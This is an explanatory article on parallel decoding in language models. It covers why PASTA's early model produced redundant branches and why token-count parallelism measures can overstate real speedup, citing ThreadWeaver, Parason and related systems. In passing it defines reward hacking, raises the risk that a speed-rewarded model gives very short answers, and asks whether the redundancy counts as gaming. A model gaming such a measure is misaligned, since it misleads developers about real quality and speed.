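# Redundant output in language models trained for parallel decoding, and whether preference optimisation removes it

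## Parallel decoding and how a model is trained for it

Parallel (or asynchronous) decoding speeds up a large language model by having it generate several stretches of one answer at the same time, instead of producing the whole answer in order, one token at a time. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or a piece of one. Each stretch generated alongside others is called a branch, or thread. The method needs a way to decide which stretches can be generated independently. Researchers first used hand-written rules about lists and paragraphs. In 2025, a group at MIT and Google trained a model to make this decision by marking the separable parts of an answer while generating it. Output from an early version of the model looked highly parallel but took nearly as long to generate as ordinary text, and the researchers attributed this to repeated content.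 They reported that a further round of training, which favoured answers that were both good and quick to generate, mitigated the problem.

### Why ordinary decoding is slow

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they generate each token from all the tokens before it. In symbols, the probability of a text of n tokens is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

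To generate one token, the model runs its input once through all its layers (a forward pass), produces a probability for every possible next token, and picks one. That token becomes part of the input to the next pass. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 passes in a row, and adding chips does not let pass 50 start before pass 49 has ended.

A chip can process a user's prompt quickly because all of its tokens already exist and can be handled together. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes generation as inherently sequential and therefore memory bound, which means the chip spends its time fetching the model's weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic with them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the chip loads enormous matrices for each new token and uses them once, while its arithmetic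 units sit idle. In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, Jin (2026) reports that generation uses less than 20% of a chip's peak throughput at small batch sizes (few texts in progress at once). Training typically uses 40 to 60%.

Because that arithmetic capacity would otherwise sit idle, a chip that loads the weights once and applies them to five branches gets five tokens in little more than the time of one. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *Skeleton-of-Thought*, reasoning that a model with B branches produces roughly B times as many tokens in the same time. They limited the claim to machines with few simultaneous requests. A busy server already uses its arithmetic units for other requests, so extra branches have to compete for them.

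Speculative decoding is another way around the bottleneck. A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This method still finishes each stretch of text before starting the next, whereas parallel decoding can start the third paragraph while the first is still incomplete.

### When two parts of an answer are independent

Jumping ahead makes sense only where the later text does not depend on the earlier text. Jin illustrates this with a geometry question about the length of a line segment. The first step of the answer gives the endpoints, (2, −2) and (10, 4), the second gives the distance formula, and the third puts the coordinates into the formula to get 10. The first two steps do not depend on each other, so the model can write them in parallel, but the third depends on both.

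Ordinary decoding makes every token wait for every earlier token, whether or not the content requires it. Jin uses the term semantic dependence for a looser structure, in which one part of a text depends on another if its content requires the other's content. Two parts are independent if neither requires the other. Which parts are independent depends on the meaning of the text, so inspecting the model's architecture can't reveal them, and most of the text does not exist yet when the decision about what to decode in parallel has to be made.

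Passages are independent in this sense if neither needs the other, even if their content overlaps. For example, two paragraphs on the causes of a war may each make sense alone but both devote three sentences to the same assassination. A model that generates the paragraphs in order can leave the assassination out of the second because the first is already in its context, which isn't the case when it generates both simultaneously.

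### Rules written by hand

The first systems identified independent parts of an answer by their layout. Skeleton-of-Thought, which needs no training, first prompts the model for an outline of three to ten points, each three to five words long. A program extracts the points by pattern matching and sends the model one request per point, all at once, with an instruction to write only that point and keep it very short. It then joins the results in order. Every request contains the whole outline but not the text that the other requests are producing. Ning and colleagues acknowledged that the method ignores dependencies between points. It did relatively poorly on mathematics and coding, where later steps use the details of earlier ones, so they added a router that sends such questions to ordinary decoding. The method more than doubled the speed on eight of twelve models. StableVicuna-13B, one of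 the exceptions, often did not follow the instruction to be brief, and its longest single points could be as long as an entire normal answer, which left little time to save.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *APAR*, put the rules in the training data instead of the prompt. They rearranged lists and paragraphs from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations into trees. The opening phrase of a list item, or the first sentence of a paragraph, became a root, and the rest became its detail. A model trained on these trees emits a special fork token after a root. The decoding program then generates the detail in one thread while another thread continues to the next root. Liu and colleagues also included conversations without this structure to teach the model when not to fork, and it seldom forked on coding and mathematics questions. On an 80-question test, the model generated on average twice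 as many tokens per second as the original model.

Both systems rely on hand-written patterns. They can fail to detect a list if a punctuation mark is missing, and they miss independent passages that do not look like lists or paragraphs. Jin points out that they also treat all the items of a list as independent, even when a later item builds on an earlier one.

### One answer through PASTA

Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the patterns with a trained model's own judgement in *Learning to Keep a Promise*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In their system, PASTA (parallel structure annotation), the model annotates its answer in a small language, and an interpreter program reads the annotations and runs the branches accordingly.

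In the geometry answer, decoding begins with a single sequence, the main thread. Where the coordinates would go, the model generates a promise tag, a placeholder for text still to come. The tag's two attributes are a topic, here "coordinates", and an estimate of the text's length in tokens, given as a multiple of ten. As soon as the tag appears, the interpreter starts a branch whose context is the question and the main thread so far, and adds an opening tag to mark the start of the promised text. The same model then generates the sentence about the coordinates and ends the branch with a closing tag.

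Meanwhile, the main thread continues past the first promise tag as if the coordinates were already available, and generates a second promise tag for the distance formula. The interpreter starts a second branch. The calculation needs the contents of both branches, so the main thread then generates a sync tag. At this tag, the interpreter pauses the main thread until every branch has finished, and makes the text of each branch available in place of its promise. The main thread then resumes and uses the coordinates and the formula to calculate the length.

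Until the sync tag, each thread has access to very little of the others' text. The interpreter enforces this with attention masks, which block a token from attending to particular other tokens. A branch can attend only to its own text and to whatever the main thread had generated before the branch began. The formula branch therefore has both promise tags in its context, but none of the coordinates branch's text. The coordinates branch started earlier, so it doesn't have even the second promise tag. To avoid repeating the coordinates branch, the formula branch can use only that branch's topic label and rough length. The instructions for preparing PASTA's training examples allowed a topic of at most three words.

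The length estimate is used to assign position numbers. A language model gives every token a position number, and the main thread has to number its next token before the branch's length is known. An estimate that is too low puts the numbers out of order once the branch joins the main thread, and one that is too high leaves a gap.

The interpreter also has to avoid wasting the time it is meant to save. Jin and colleagues kept the stored state of all threads in one common pool, where the threads add their entries in turn and the masks keep them separate. This avoids the copying in a simpler design, which would give each possible branch its own block of memory, copy the shared text into every block, and copy the finished branches back at the end.

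### The critical path

Jin and colleagues traced a wordier version of this answer step by step, where one step is one forward pass. The main thread generates the first promise tag at step 1, the second at step 2 and the sync tag at step 3. Step 3 yields three tokens, one for each thread. The formula branch closes at step 22 and the coordinates branch at step 34, and the main thread then continues. The two branches take 33 steps in parallel, compared with more than fifty if they had run one after the other.

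The critical path, the longest chain of tokens that the model must generate one after another, sets the minimum time for the answer. Here it runs from the first promise tag through the coordinates branch to the final calculation. The formula branch is not on this path, so it could be twelve tokens longer without delaying the answer, and shortening it would save no time. Every unnecessary token in the coordinates branch or after the sync tag adds a full step. Sync tags can also slow generation, because the main thread is idle until the slowest branch finishes, and PASTA's instructions for preparing examples say to use them sparingly.

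### Two stages of training and a puzzle

A model usually first learns to use these tags through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers by raising the probability of the example's next token at each position. SFT does not measure how long an answer takes to generate.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers mostly use it to improve quality, but they can base the preference on anything they can score, including speed.

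In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. A program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. In another project in the same thesis, Jin gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, then reduced the reward according to how much memory the model had used.

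Any such score can lead to reward hacking, where the model scores well on the measure used in training but does badly at what the measure stands for. Jin and colleagues were aware of one obvious risk, that a model rewarded for finishing quickly might simply give very short answers.

PASTA's training uses two of these methods in sequence. The first is supervised fine-tuning on answers that already contain the tags, and the second is preference optimisation on a score that combines quality and speed.

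After the first stage, the model divided its answers into branches, as the examples had taught it to, and its output scored high on the researchers' measure of parallelism. But it decoded hardly any faster than a model that generated its answers in the ordinary way. The interpreter probably wasn't the cause, since it ran the models from the second stage at speeds in keeping with their parallelism. Jin and colleagues said the model had learned "to generate redundant content", which hurt both quality and speed. A year later, Jin wrote that "redundant parallel branches" inflated the measure of parallelism without making decoding any faster.

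## Why counting parallel tokens does not measure speed

A repetitive answer can look highly parallel because the usual measure of parallelism counts every token the model generated, needed or not. Jin and colleagues reported that measure alongside two others. For a single prompt, the three are:

theoretical parallelism = T / C

theoretical speedup = S / C

realised speedup = t₀ / t₁

Here T is the number of tokens in the parallel model's answer, and C is the length of its critical path. S is the number of tokens in the answer to the same prompt from a sequential baseline, a model that generates text one token at a time. The decoding times of the baseline and the parallel model are t₀ and t₁. PASTA's baseline was the same underlying model, trained on the same example answers without the tags. Jin and colleagues also left tags out of T, so a model cannot raise its parallelism just by adding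 tags.

Only theoretical parallelism has T in the numerator. The other two ratios start from the baseline's answer, which the parallel model has no way to lengthen. Dividing parallelism by theoretical speedup cancels C and leaves T / S, the length of the parallel answer relative to the baseline's. Put differently:

theoretical speedup = theoretical parallelism × S / T

Parallelism and speedup are equal when both models' answers are the same length. If the parallel answer is twice as long as the baseline's, the model's parallelism is twice its speedup.

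### Three invented answers

Suppose the baseline answers a question in 300 tokens, and three models that decode in parallel answer the same question. For simplicity, each main thread contains only ordinary text and waits while its branches run, so the critical path is the main thread plus the longest branch.

| Answer | Main thread | Branches | Total tokens (T) | Critical path (C) | Theoretical parallelism | Theoretical speedup |
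|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | three of 100 tokens, all useful | 320 | 120 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| B | 20 | three of 280 tokens, each repeating nearly the whole answer | 860 | 300 | 2.87 | 1.00 |
| C | 30 | six of 100 tokens, three of them duplicates | 630 | 130 | 4.85 | 2.31 |

Answer A shows parallel decoding working as intended. It is slightly longer than the baseline's answer because dividing the work takes some extra text, but it is ready in 120 steps instead of 300.

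Answer B takes 300 steps, as many as ordinary decoding, yet its parallelism is higher than A's. With a 20-token main thread and three equal branches of b tokens, parallelism is (20 + 3b) / (20 + b). This rises towards 3 as the branches get longer, whatever they contain. Theoretical speedup is 300 / (20 + b), which falls as the branches get longer and drops below 1 once b passes 280. Padding every branch therefore raises parallelism but lowers theoretical speedup. Jin and colleagues saw something similar when they tried parallelism as the only measure of efficiency in PASTA's training and got a model with poor speedup.

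Answer C has the highest parallelism of the three and is still fast. Its duplicates run alongside the useful branches and finish at the same time, so they add no steps. The only delay comes from the ten extra main-thread tokens that start them, which make C about 8% slower than A. In general, a duplicate adds almost no time if it is no longer than the longest branch. It does require more computation, since the model generates nearly twice as many tokens for C as for A. The chip also has to store the state of the duplicate branches, and the main thread has to attend to their text when it resumes.

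Theoretical speedup is therefore a poor guide to redundancy, although it is a good guide to waiting time. T / S is a better warning sign, at 1.07 for A, 2.87 for B and 2.10 for C, but it only shows that an answer is long. Three branches of useful extra detail would raise it just as much as three duplicates, so telling them apart requires comparing the content of the branches.

The early PASTA model must have been closer to B than to C, because it had high parallelism but almost no gain in speed. If its duplicates had been short and off the critical path, it would still have been fast.

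### Speedup on a fixed amount of work

Measuring parallelism is less misleading in ordinary computing, where the amount of work is usually fixed in advance. The textbook *Parallel Optimization* (2026) gives the example of multiplying each of n numbers by a constant and adding another number to each result. This takes 2n steps on a machine that does one operation at a time. A machine with a separate multiplier and adder can overlap the operations and finish in n + 1 steps, which is nearly twice as fast. All 2n operations are necessary either way, so the gain is real.

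The standard limit on such gains is Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the work has to run serially and the rest divides evenly among P processors, then

speedup ≤ 1 / (s + (1 − s) / P)

Even with unlimited processors, the speedup cannot exceed 1 / s. In answer A, 20 of the 320 tokens are serial and the rest are divided among three branches, so the formula gives a speedup of 2.67. For B it gives 2.87. These numbers match the theoretical parallelism in the table because parallelism measures how much faster the model generates an output in parallel than it would generate the same output one token at a time. For B, that means a comparison with a sequential answer of 860 tokens, which is not a realistic alternative because the ordinary model needs only 300.

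Parallelism does track a language model's speed when something else fixes the amount of text. In FastDriveCoT, a system for self-driving cars, a model writes its reasoning into the fields of a template. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that generation time grew linearly with the number of tokens on the critical path. The measured speedup was only slightly below the average number of tokens per forward pass, a measure of parallelism. This is probably because the parallel and sequential versions fill in the same fields and so write about the same amount. A general-purpose model has no such template to fix the length of its output.

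### Two notions of efficiency in ThreadWeaver

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, compared the two kinds of measure on real output. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to split its reasoning about mathematics problems into parallel threads. The baseline was the same model trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems, without threads. They call T / C self-parallelism speedup. The table gives their results on six sets of problems, with token counts in thousands.

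| Benchmark | Baseline tokens | ThreadWeaver total tokens | ThreadWeaver critical path | Self-parallelism speedup | Speedup over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 19.4 | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.25× | 1.14× |
| AIME25 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 24.0 | 1.18× | 1.03× |
| AMC23 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 1.25× | 1.16× |
| MATH500 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 1.22× | 1.23× |
| Minerva Math | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 1.14× | 1.53× |
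| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 15.5 | 12.8 | 1.22× | 1.21× |

On AIME25, a set of competition problems, the parallel model was 3% faster than the baseline, although its speedup measured by self-parallelism was 18%. It wrote 27,300 tokens where the baseline wrote 24,600, and the extra text used up most of the time the threads saved. Self-parallelism also overstates the gain over the baseline on the other two competition sets, AIME24 and AMC23, but by less.

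Minerva Math shows the opposite pattern, with the lowest self-parallelism of the six (1.14) but a speedup of 1.53. The token counts suggest that most of this gain came from writing less. The parallel model wrote about a fifth less text than the baseline, which by itself accounts for a factor of 1.26 (10.6 / 8.4), while running threads in parallel added a factor of 1.15 (8.4 / 7.3). Lian and colleagues attribute the large speedup to problems with many independent sub-computations or checks, but this fits their own table poorly, because such problems should raise self-parallelism.

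Theoretical speedup can therefore also mislead a reader who takes it as evidence of good parallel structure. It rises when the model divides its work well, but also when the model simply stops sooner, so it needs a quality check alongside it. On Minerva Math, the shorter reasoning did little harm, with 43.7% of answers correct against the baseline's 43.9%. Lian and colleagues also recalculated the speedups using only attempts where both models were right, and the average over the six benchmarks barely changed, from 1.22 to 1.21.

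They concluded that researchers should compare a parallel model with a sequential one trained and tested under similar conditions. Unlike a sequential model, a parallel model has to write outlines that assign work to each thread, and its threads may repeat one another. In one of their examples, the model had to count the zeros at the end of 42!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 42. It assigned the main calculation to one thread and a check on smaller numbers to another, but each thread did both. Self-parallelism counts this duplicated work as extra parallelism.

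The similar conditions matter because S is in the numerator of theoretical speedup. If the baseline in the invented example had been 600 tokens long, answer A's speedup would have doubled to 5, and even B's would have reached 2, without any change to either answer.

Training can raise the ratio of total tokens to critical path while also lengthening the critical path. A later paper, *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to encourage a model to place more of its reasoning in parallel branches. In one configuration, the ratio rose from 1.27 to 1.75, but the critical path grew from about 14,100 tokens to 16,600, so the model needed about 18% more steps to finish. Its accuracy rose by two percentage points, which suggests that some of the additional text was useful. Other configurations also penalised long critical paths, and two of those reduced the path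 to about 13,200 tokens. *Parason* calls the ratio the "acceleration ratio", which is easy to mistake for a speed gain over an ordinary model.

### How the average changes the figure

Each of these ratios is for a single prompt, and researchers have to combine hundreds of them into one number. Suppose a baseline model takes 10 seconds to answer one prompt and 100 seconds to answer another, while a parallel model takes 5 and 200. The parallel model's speedups over the baseline are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25. The baseline's speedups over the parallel model are 0.5 and 2, which have the same mean. The arithmetic mean therefore makes each model look 25% faster than the other.

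The geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root, avoids this contradiction. Here it is 1, whichever model serves as the baseline. Jin and colleagues used it for that reason, although papers on parallel decoding usually report arithmetic means. The arithmetic mean is never lower, and the gap grows as the ratios spread out. PASTA's speedups of 1.21 to 1.93 become 1.57 to 2.6 under the arithmetic mean, so comparing its geometric mean with another system's arithmetic mean can greatly understate PASTA's relative speed. The large difference between the two means also shows that the speedups varied widely between prompts.

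Neither mean gives the total time saved. In the example, someone who needs both answers waits 110 seconds with the baseline and 205 with the parallel model. Lian and colleagues gave figures of both kinds for ThreadWeaver. Averaging the speedups on individual problems within each benchmark, and then across the six benchmarks, gives 1.22. Dividing the baseline's mean token count by ThreadWeaver's mean critical path, 15,100 by 13,200, gives 1.14. This figure is lower because long problems count for more in it and the model gained less on some of the longest. A user can expect a speedup closer to 1.22 on a problem picked at random and closer to 1.14 over a whole workload.

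### From token counts to seconds

Theoretical speedup assumes that every step takes the same time and that starting and joining branches takes none. Testing this requires timing actual runs. Lian and colleagues timed 50 problems from MATH500, running each eight times. Ordinary decoding on one GPU took 162.34 seconds on average. Spreading the threads over four GPUs reduced this to 142.21 seconds, which is 12% less time and a speedup of 1.14.

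Lian and colleagues noted that the measured speedup of 1.14 is below the 1.23 gain in token counts on the full benchmark, and attributed the difference to system overhead. The choice of average could explain much of it. The 1.14 is a ratio of mean times, whereas the 1.23 is a mean of separate ratios. For MATH500, the ratio of mean token counts (7,200 to 6,400) is about 1.13, almost the same as the measured speedup. The 50 timed problems may not be typical of all 500, so this doesn't show that the overhead was negligible, but the two published figures are not evidence that it was large.

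Some overhead is likely. ThreadWeaver's control program sends each thread to the server as a separate request, which may have to queue. When the threads finish, the model has to process the text of all but the first before it can continue, and duplicates make that text longer. Lian and colleagues found that neither queueing nor this extra processing became a bottleneck in their tests. Parason had a wider gap between its token ratio and its measured speedup. On AIME24 problems grouped by difficulty, its ratio of total tokens to critical path stayed between 1.70 and 1.74. Parallel execution was 1.62 times as fast as sequential execution on the easy problems, 1.38 times on the medium ones and 1.47 times on the hard ones.

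The steps themselves also get slower as the chip handles more text at once. Gandhi, Hari and colleagues (2026), in *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving*, studied this on servers that process many users' requests together. On such a server, each forward pass adds one token to every active sequence, and the pass takes longer as the number of sequences and the total length of their contexts grow. A request with six branches puts six sequences into the pass. It gets six tokens in return, while a neighbouring request with no branches waits just as long for one. Gandhi and colleagues call the added delay the branch externality:

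E = T(widened step) − T(basic step)

In this formula, T stands for time, and a basic step generates one token for each request. When every branch ran immediately on a busy server, steps at the worst moments took over 150 milliseconds longer than basic steps, against a target of 50 milliseconds per token. The server produced more tokens in total but delivered fewer of them on time. The token count was therefore a misleading measure of speed for the whole server, much as it is for a single answer.

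Their remedy was a controller that predicts the delay before each step and holds back some branches if other requests would miss their targets. This does not change what the model writes, but it does change which branches add time. If a server can run only three branches of answer C at a time, the six branches take 200 steps instead of 100. The critical path no longer determines the total time, and the answer is ready after 230 steps, a speedup of 1.30 instead of 2.31. Answer A has only three branches, so its speedup stays at 2.5.

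## Why supervised fine-tuning produces repeated content

PASTA's repetition appeared in a model that had completed only the first of its two training stages, so the cause must lie in the example answers, in how the model learned from them, or in the conditions under which branches run. Jin and colleagues reported the repetition but ran no experiment to isolate its cause. Their description of the training, together with results from related systems, makes some explanations more likely than others.

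### Turning ordinary answers into examples

For the first stage, Jin and colleagues took 100,000 existing answers from SlimOrca, a public dataset of instructions and responses, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to insert PASTA's tags. They gave Gemini a description of the tag language and seven hand-annotated answers as examples. Only 87,000 of the 100,000 were completed, which they attributed to limits on their access to the model.

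Gemini was told to mark a sentence for parallel generation only if the text after it did not need it as context. This tests only whether later text depends on the sentence, so two passages that make much the same point can both pass.

In one of the hand-annotated answers, a branch repeats information from the main thread. The question quotes a passage about the record company CBS/Sony and asks when CDs reached the American market. The answer's opening sentence, which stays in the main thread, gives the year, 1983. Three branches follow, with the topics "joint venture", "japan production plant" and "impact". The production-plant branch describes a factory in Japan and ends with the statement that CBS could then supply some of the first CDs for the American market in 1983. The human annotator added tags without changing the wording, so the repetition remained in an example that Gemini was to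 follow.

### Learning to skip a branch

The model then learned to reproduce the annotated answers one token at a time, with three changes to the usual procedure.

In a training example, the text of each branch comes directly after its promise tag. The attention mask hides that text from everything after it until the next sync tag. A model trained on the compact-disc answer would therefore have to predict the sentences about the factory without access to those about the joint venture, as it must when it generates its own answer.

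Jin and colleagues also changed what the model has to predict at a promise tag. Normally the target is the next token in the example, which here would be the start of the branch. They used the first token after the branch instead, so the main thread learns to skip the text it has just promised. In the compact-disc answer, the target at the "joint venture" tag would be the next promise tag.

Finally, the model learned to estimate the branch lengths that go into the promise tags. The example branches were short, with a median length of just under 40 tokens.

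Apart from these changes, this is ordinary next-token training, which minimises

loss = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | Vᵢ)

where yᵢ is a target token and Vᵢ is the text that the mask leaves visible at that point. The formula has no term for the number of branches, the critical path or the decoding time, so it rewards neither parallelism nor speed. The model divides its answers into branches only because the examples do. It also generates no answers of its own during this stage, which means that training cannot register that two branches came out alike. Nor can the model have learned to repeat itself as a way of raising a parallelism score, since no such score existed yet. That bears on whether the fault counts as gaming.

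The sequential baseline learned from the same SlimOrca answers, so any wordiness in them, like the second mention of 1983, should appear in both models and largely cancel out in a comparison. The extra repetition therefore probably came from the tags, the mask or the changed targets.

### Branches that cannot see one another

The attention mask is the most obvious possible cause of the repetition, because a branch cannot avoid repeating text that the mask hides from it. Supervised fine-tuning does not solve this, even if the model learns to imitate good examples perfectly.

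Suppose every training answer about the causes of a war has two passages, each about one of three subjects: an assassination, the alliances or the arms race. The assassination is the subject of the first passage in 50% of the answers, the second in 40% and neither in 10%. It is never the subject of both. The alliances and the arms race share the remaining places equally, so each is the subject of 25% of first passages and 30% of second passages.

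A model that has learned these frequencies exactly, but generates the passages in separate branches, chooses the two subjects independently:

P(b₁, b₂ | question) = P(b₁ | question) · P(b₂ | question)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the two branches. If the model samples subjects according to their probabilities, both branches describe the assassination in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of answers. In their tests, Jin and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If a single token determined the subject, greedy decoding would pick the assassination for both branches every time, although no training answer describes it in both. More fine-tuning would not help, because these probabilities are already the best predictions the model can make from the tokens it can attend to under the mask.

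*Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this by comparing several copies of a model that could read one another's text as it appeared with copies that worked independently. One task was to produce lists, such as 100 male names, and the score counted only distinct items across all copies. With few copies and little text, the two arrangements did about equally well. With more copies, or more text from each, the independent copies repeated one another more and fell further behind.

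Random choice would produce this pattern. If two threads each choose k different names at random from a pool of M, they have k²/M names in common on average. With a pool of 200, two lists of 10 share an average of half a name, or 5% of each list, while two lists of 50 share 12.5 names, or 25%. Lists from real models would probably overlap more, because the models favour common names.

The copies in this experiment had less guidance than PASTA's branches, because each had the whole task and no topic of its own. Hsu and colleagues also prompted existing models without training them. Their result supports the general claim that threads hidden from one another repeat content, but it does not establish how much of PASTA's repetition arose this way.

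The mask cannot be the whole explanation. It stayed in place during the preference stage, yet PASTA's speed matched its parallelism much better afterwards. A model can evidently learn to divide up an answer without access to the other branches.

### Answers written in order and cut up afterwards

Each sentence in a SlimOrca answer was written with all the earlier ones visible. For example, the production-plant branch mentions "this joint collaboration", referring to the joint-venture branch. A model that generates the two branches in parallel has to produce that phrase without seeing the text it refers to. It can do this here because the question also mentions the joint venture. When the question doesn't include the missing background, the model has to guess it or repeat it in the branch. None of the examples shows a branch written for parallel generation.

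However, this explanation has a weakness: text written in order usually avoids repetition, because the writer knows what has already been said. A model that imitates such passages should learn to leave things out, so its typical fault should be gaps. Cut-up answers lead to repetition mainly through independent choices like those in the war example, so this cause depends on the mask.

The production-plant branch can attend to the opening sentence, so hidden text cannot explain why it repeats the date 1983. The repetition is ordinary wordiness, which the baseline would have learned too.

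### A label of three words

Since branches cannot read one another, the topic labels have to divide the work between them. Gemini and the human annotators wrote each label for a finished passage, whose limits were already set. When the model generates an answer, it writes the label first, and the branch has to infer from those few words what to cover. The label "japan production plant", for example, doesn't specify whether the branch should explain the joint venture that built the plant. ThreadWeaver's duplicated threads, which each did both the main calculation and the check, suggest that assigning separate jobs does not always prevent threads from repeating each other's work.

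The first branch to start does not have even the other branches' labels. The joint-venture branch would therefore have no sign that another branch will cover the factory, and it could reasonably cover all the events itself.

*Planned Diffusion* (Israel, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later project that Jin co-led, provides evidence that labels matter. Its model first writes a plan with the topic and length of every passage. It then generates all the passages at once by diffusion, which starts from blank positions and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order. The training data were again SlimOrca answers that a Gemini model had annotated with topics of at most three words. Israel and colleagues measured quality by how often a judge model preferred the system's answers to an ordinary model's, corrected for length, so 50% means equal quality. Retraining the system without topic labels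 halved its score, from 46.65% to 23.33%. Removing the sync tags instead lowered the score by less than four points.

Labels are essential in that system, but Israel and colleagues did not measure repetition. Passages without labels could have lost quality because they were irrelevant or disconnected rather than repetitive. The test also compared a short label only with no label, so it does not show whether a more detailed label would reduce overlap.

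### A main thread that does the branches' work

A branch and the main thread can also repeat each other. If the model has not fully learned to skip promised text, the main thread may write the passage itself, without access to the branch's version.

How much time the restated text adds depends on when the model generates it. The table uses answer A from the earlier invented example, which has a 20-token main thread, three branches of 100 tokens and a sequential baseline of 300 tokens. The restated text comes either before the sync tag (while the branches run) or after it.

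| What the main thread does | Total tokens (T) | Critical path (C) | Theoretical parallelism | Theoretical speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the branches | 320 | 120 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| Restates 100 tokens while they run | 420 | 120 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Restates 280 tokens while they run | 600 | 300 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Restates 100 tokens after the sync tag | 420 | 220 | 1.91 | 1.36 |

While the branches run, the main thread can repeat up to 100 tokens without delaying the answer. The repetition also raises the measure of parallelism. Beyond 100 tokens, the main thread becomes the longest chain, and every further token adds a step. At 280 tokens, it has written the whole answer itself, and the branches have saved no time. After the sync tag, every repeated token adds a step, including the first.

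Restating text after the sync tag lowers both parallelism and speed, so it is hard to reconcile with the model's high parallelism. Long restatements before the tag and overlong branches that repeat one another are both more consistent with it. Jin later referred to "redundant parallel branches", which suggests that the repetition was between branches.

Israel and colleagues, who used the early PASTA model as a comparison, gave a different diagnosis. They wrote that without further training it "fails to properly learn the control tag semantics". Both accounts could be true, since a model that does not treat a promise tag as a stand-in for text would probably write that text again. Counting how often branches overlap with the main thread, and how often with each other, would help to distinguish the two accounts, but neither group published such a count.

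### What the related systems suggest

Inaccurate estimates of branch length seem unlikely to cause the repetition. The main thread uses these estimates to number its tokens, so errors could have disrupted the model's output. But when Jin and colleagues gave the model the true lengths instead, neither quality nor speed improved.

*Planned Diffusion* comes closest to testing the other causes, although Israel and colleagues did not design it as a test. One version of their system, which generates each passage without access to the others, shares four conditions with the early PASTA model: supervised fine-tuning only, answers cut up after they were written, short labels and hidden branches. Yet it generated about 3% fewer tokens than the ordinary model and ran 1.81 times as fast. Those four conditions together are evidently not enough to cause PASTA's slowdown.

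Three differences could explain why. The plan fixes the length of each passage in advance, so a passage that repeats another cannot exceed its planned length. All the ordinary text is inside the passages, so no main thread can restate them. The model also has the full list of topics before it starts each passage. The first two differences suggest that PASTA lost its speed because its branches or main thread were longer than they should have been. This evidence is indirect because the systems also used different base models and generation methods. A fixed-length passage can still contain repetition, which would lower quality without affecting speed.

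### Earlier forms of the problem

Machine translation researchers had met the independence problem years earlier, when they tried to generate all the words of a sentence at once. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the phrase "Thank you", which can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. A model that chooses each word without knowing the other can mix the two translations and produce "Danke Dank". The paper calls this the multimodality problem. Translations from such models often repeated some words and left out others.

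The war example has the same problem, but with passages instead of words. Translation is easier because the source sentence fixes most of the content, whereas an open question leaves a model free to choose what to include and where.

Gu and colleagues reduced the problem by training on translations from an ordinary model, which were more consistent than human ones. If one phrasing dominates the training data, independent choices are more likely to agree. The equivalent for PASTA would be examples that always divide a given kind of answer in the same way. In *Mask-Predict* (2019), Ghazvininejad and colleagues instead had a model produce a complete translation in one pass, then repeatedly replace the words with the lowest predicted probability, using the rest of the sentence as context. This greatly reduced repetition. Diffusion language models later applied repeated refinement to general text.

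Research on ordinary language models had found a different kind of repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that models often fall into loops when the decoding method looks for the most probable text. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. To avoid this, they sampled at random from the more probable tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) argued in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that the training objective also causes repetition. They added a penalty for giving high probability to tokens that had already appeared, which reduced repetition.

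PASTA combined that training objective with greedy decoding, so it was exposed to both problems. But these loops form when a model can see its earlier text, and the mask hides each branch's text from the others. For the same reason, the penalty on earlier tokens would not carry over directly. A loop could still make a single branch too long, or start in the main thread after a sync tag. The sequential baseline also used greedy decoding, though, so a tendency shared by both models would not explain why the parallel model gained so little speed.

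### Writing examples for separate branches

One remedy is to rewrite the training answers so that each branch stands alone. Yang, An and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical and scientific reasoning in *Multiverse*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert 1,000 reasoning texts into parallel form in five stages. Gemini summarised the steps, identified those that could run in parallel, put them into a parallel structure and restored the original detail. In the last stage, it added an outline and a conclusion to each parallel block and rewrote every branch, removing words such as "similarly" that refer to earlier text.

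The instructions for that stage include "minimize redundant information across paths", where a path is a branch. They also require each branch to include enough context to make sense alone. These aims conflict whenever two branches need the same fact.

In one example from the finished data, the conflict results in duplicate calculations. The task is to find, for each of four points, the sum of its distances to the other three. Each point has its own branch, which calculates three distances. There are only six distances between four points, but the branches calculate twelve, so every distance appears twice. This doubles the computation but adds little time, since the branches run in parallel and each does only three calculations, where a sequential answer would need six.

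The trained model's output also overlaps. In one problem about counting paths on a grid, two branches handle symmetrical cases, and each calculates that there are 21 ways to divide one direction and 7 ways to divide the other. A sequential answer could have doubled the first result by symmetry.

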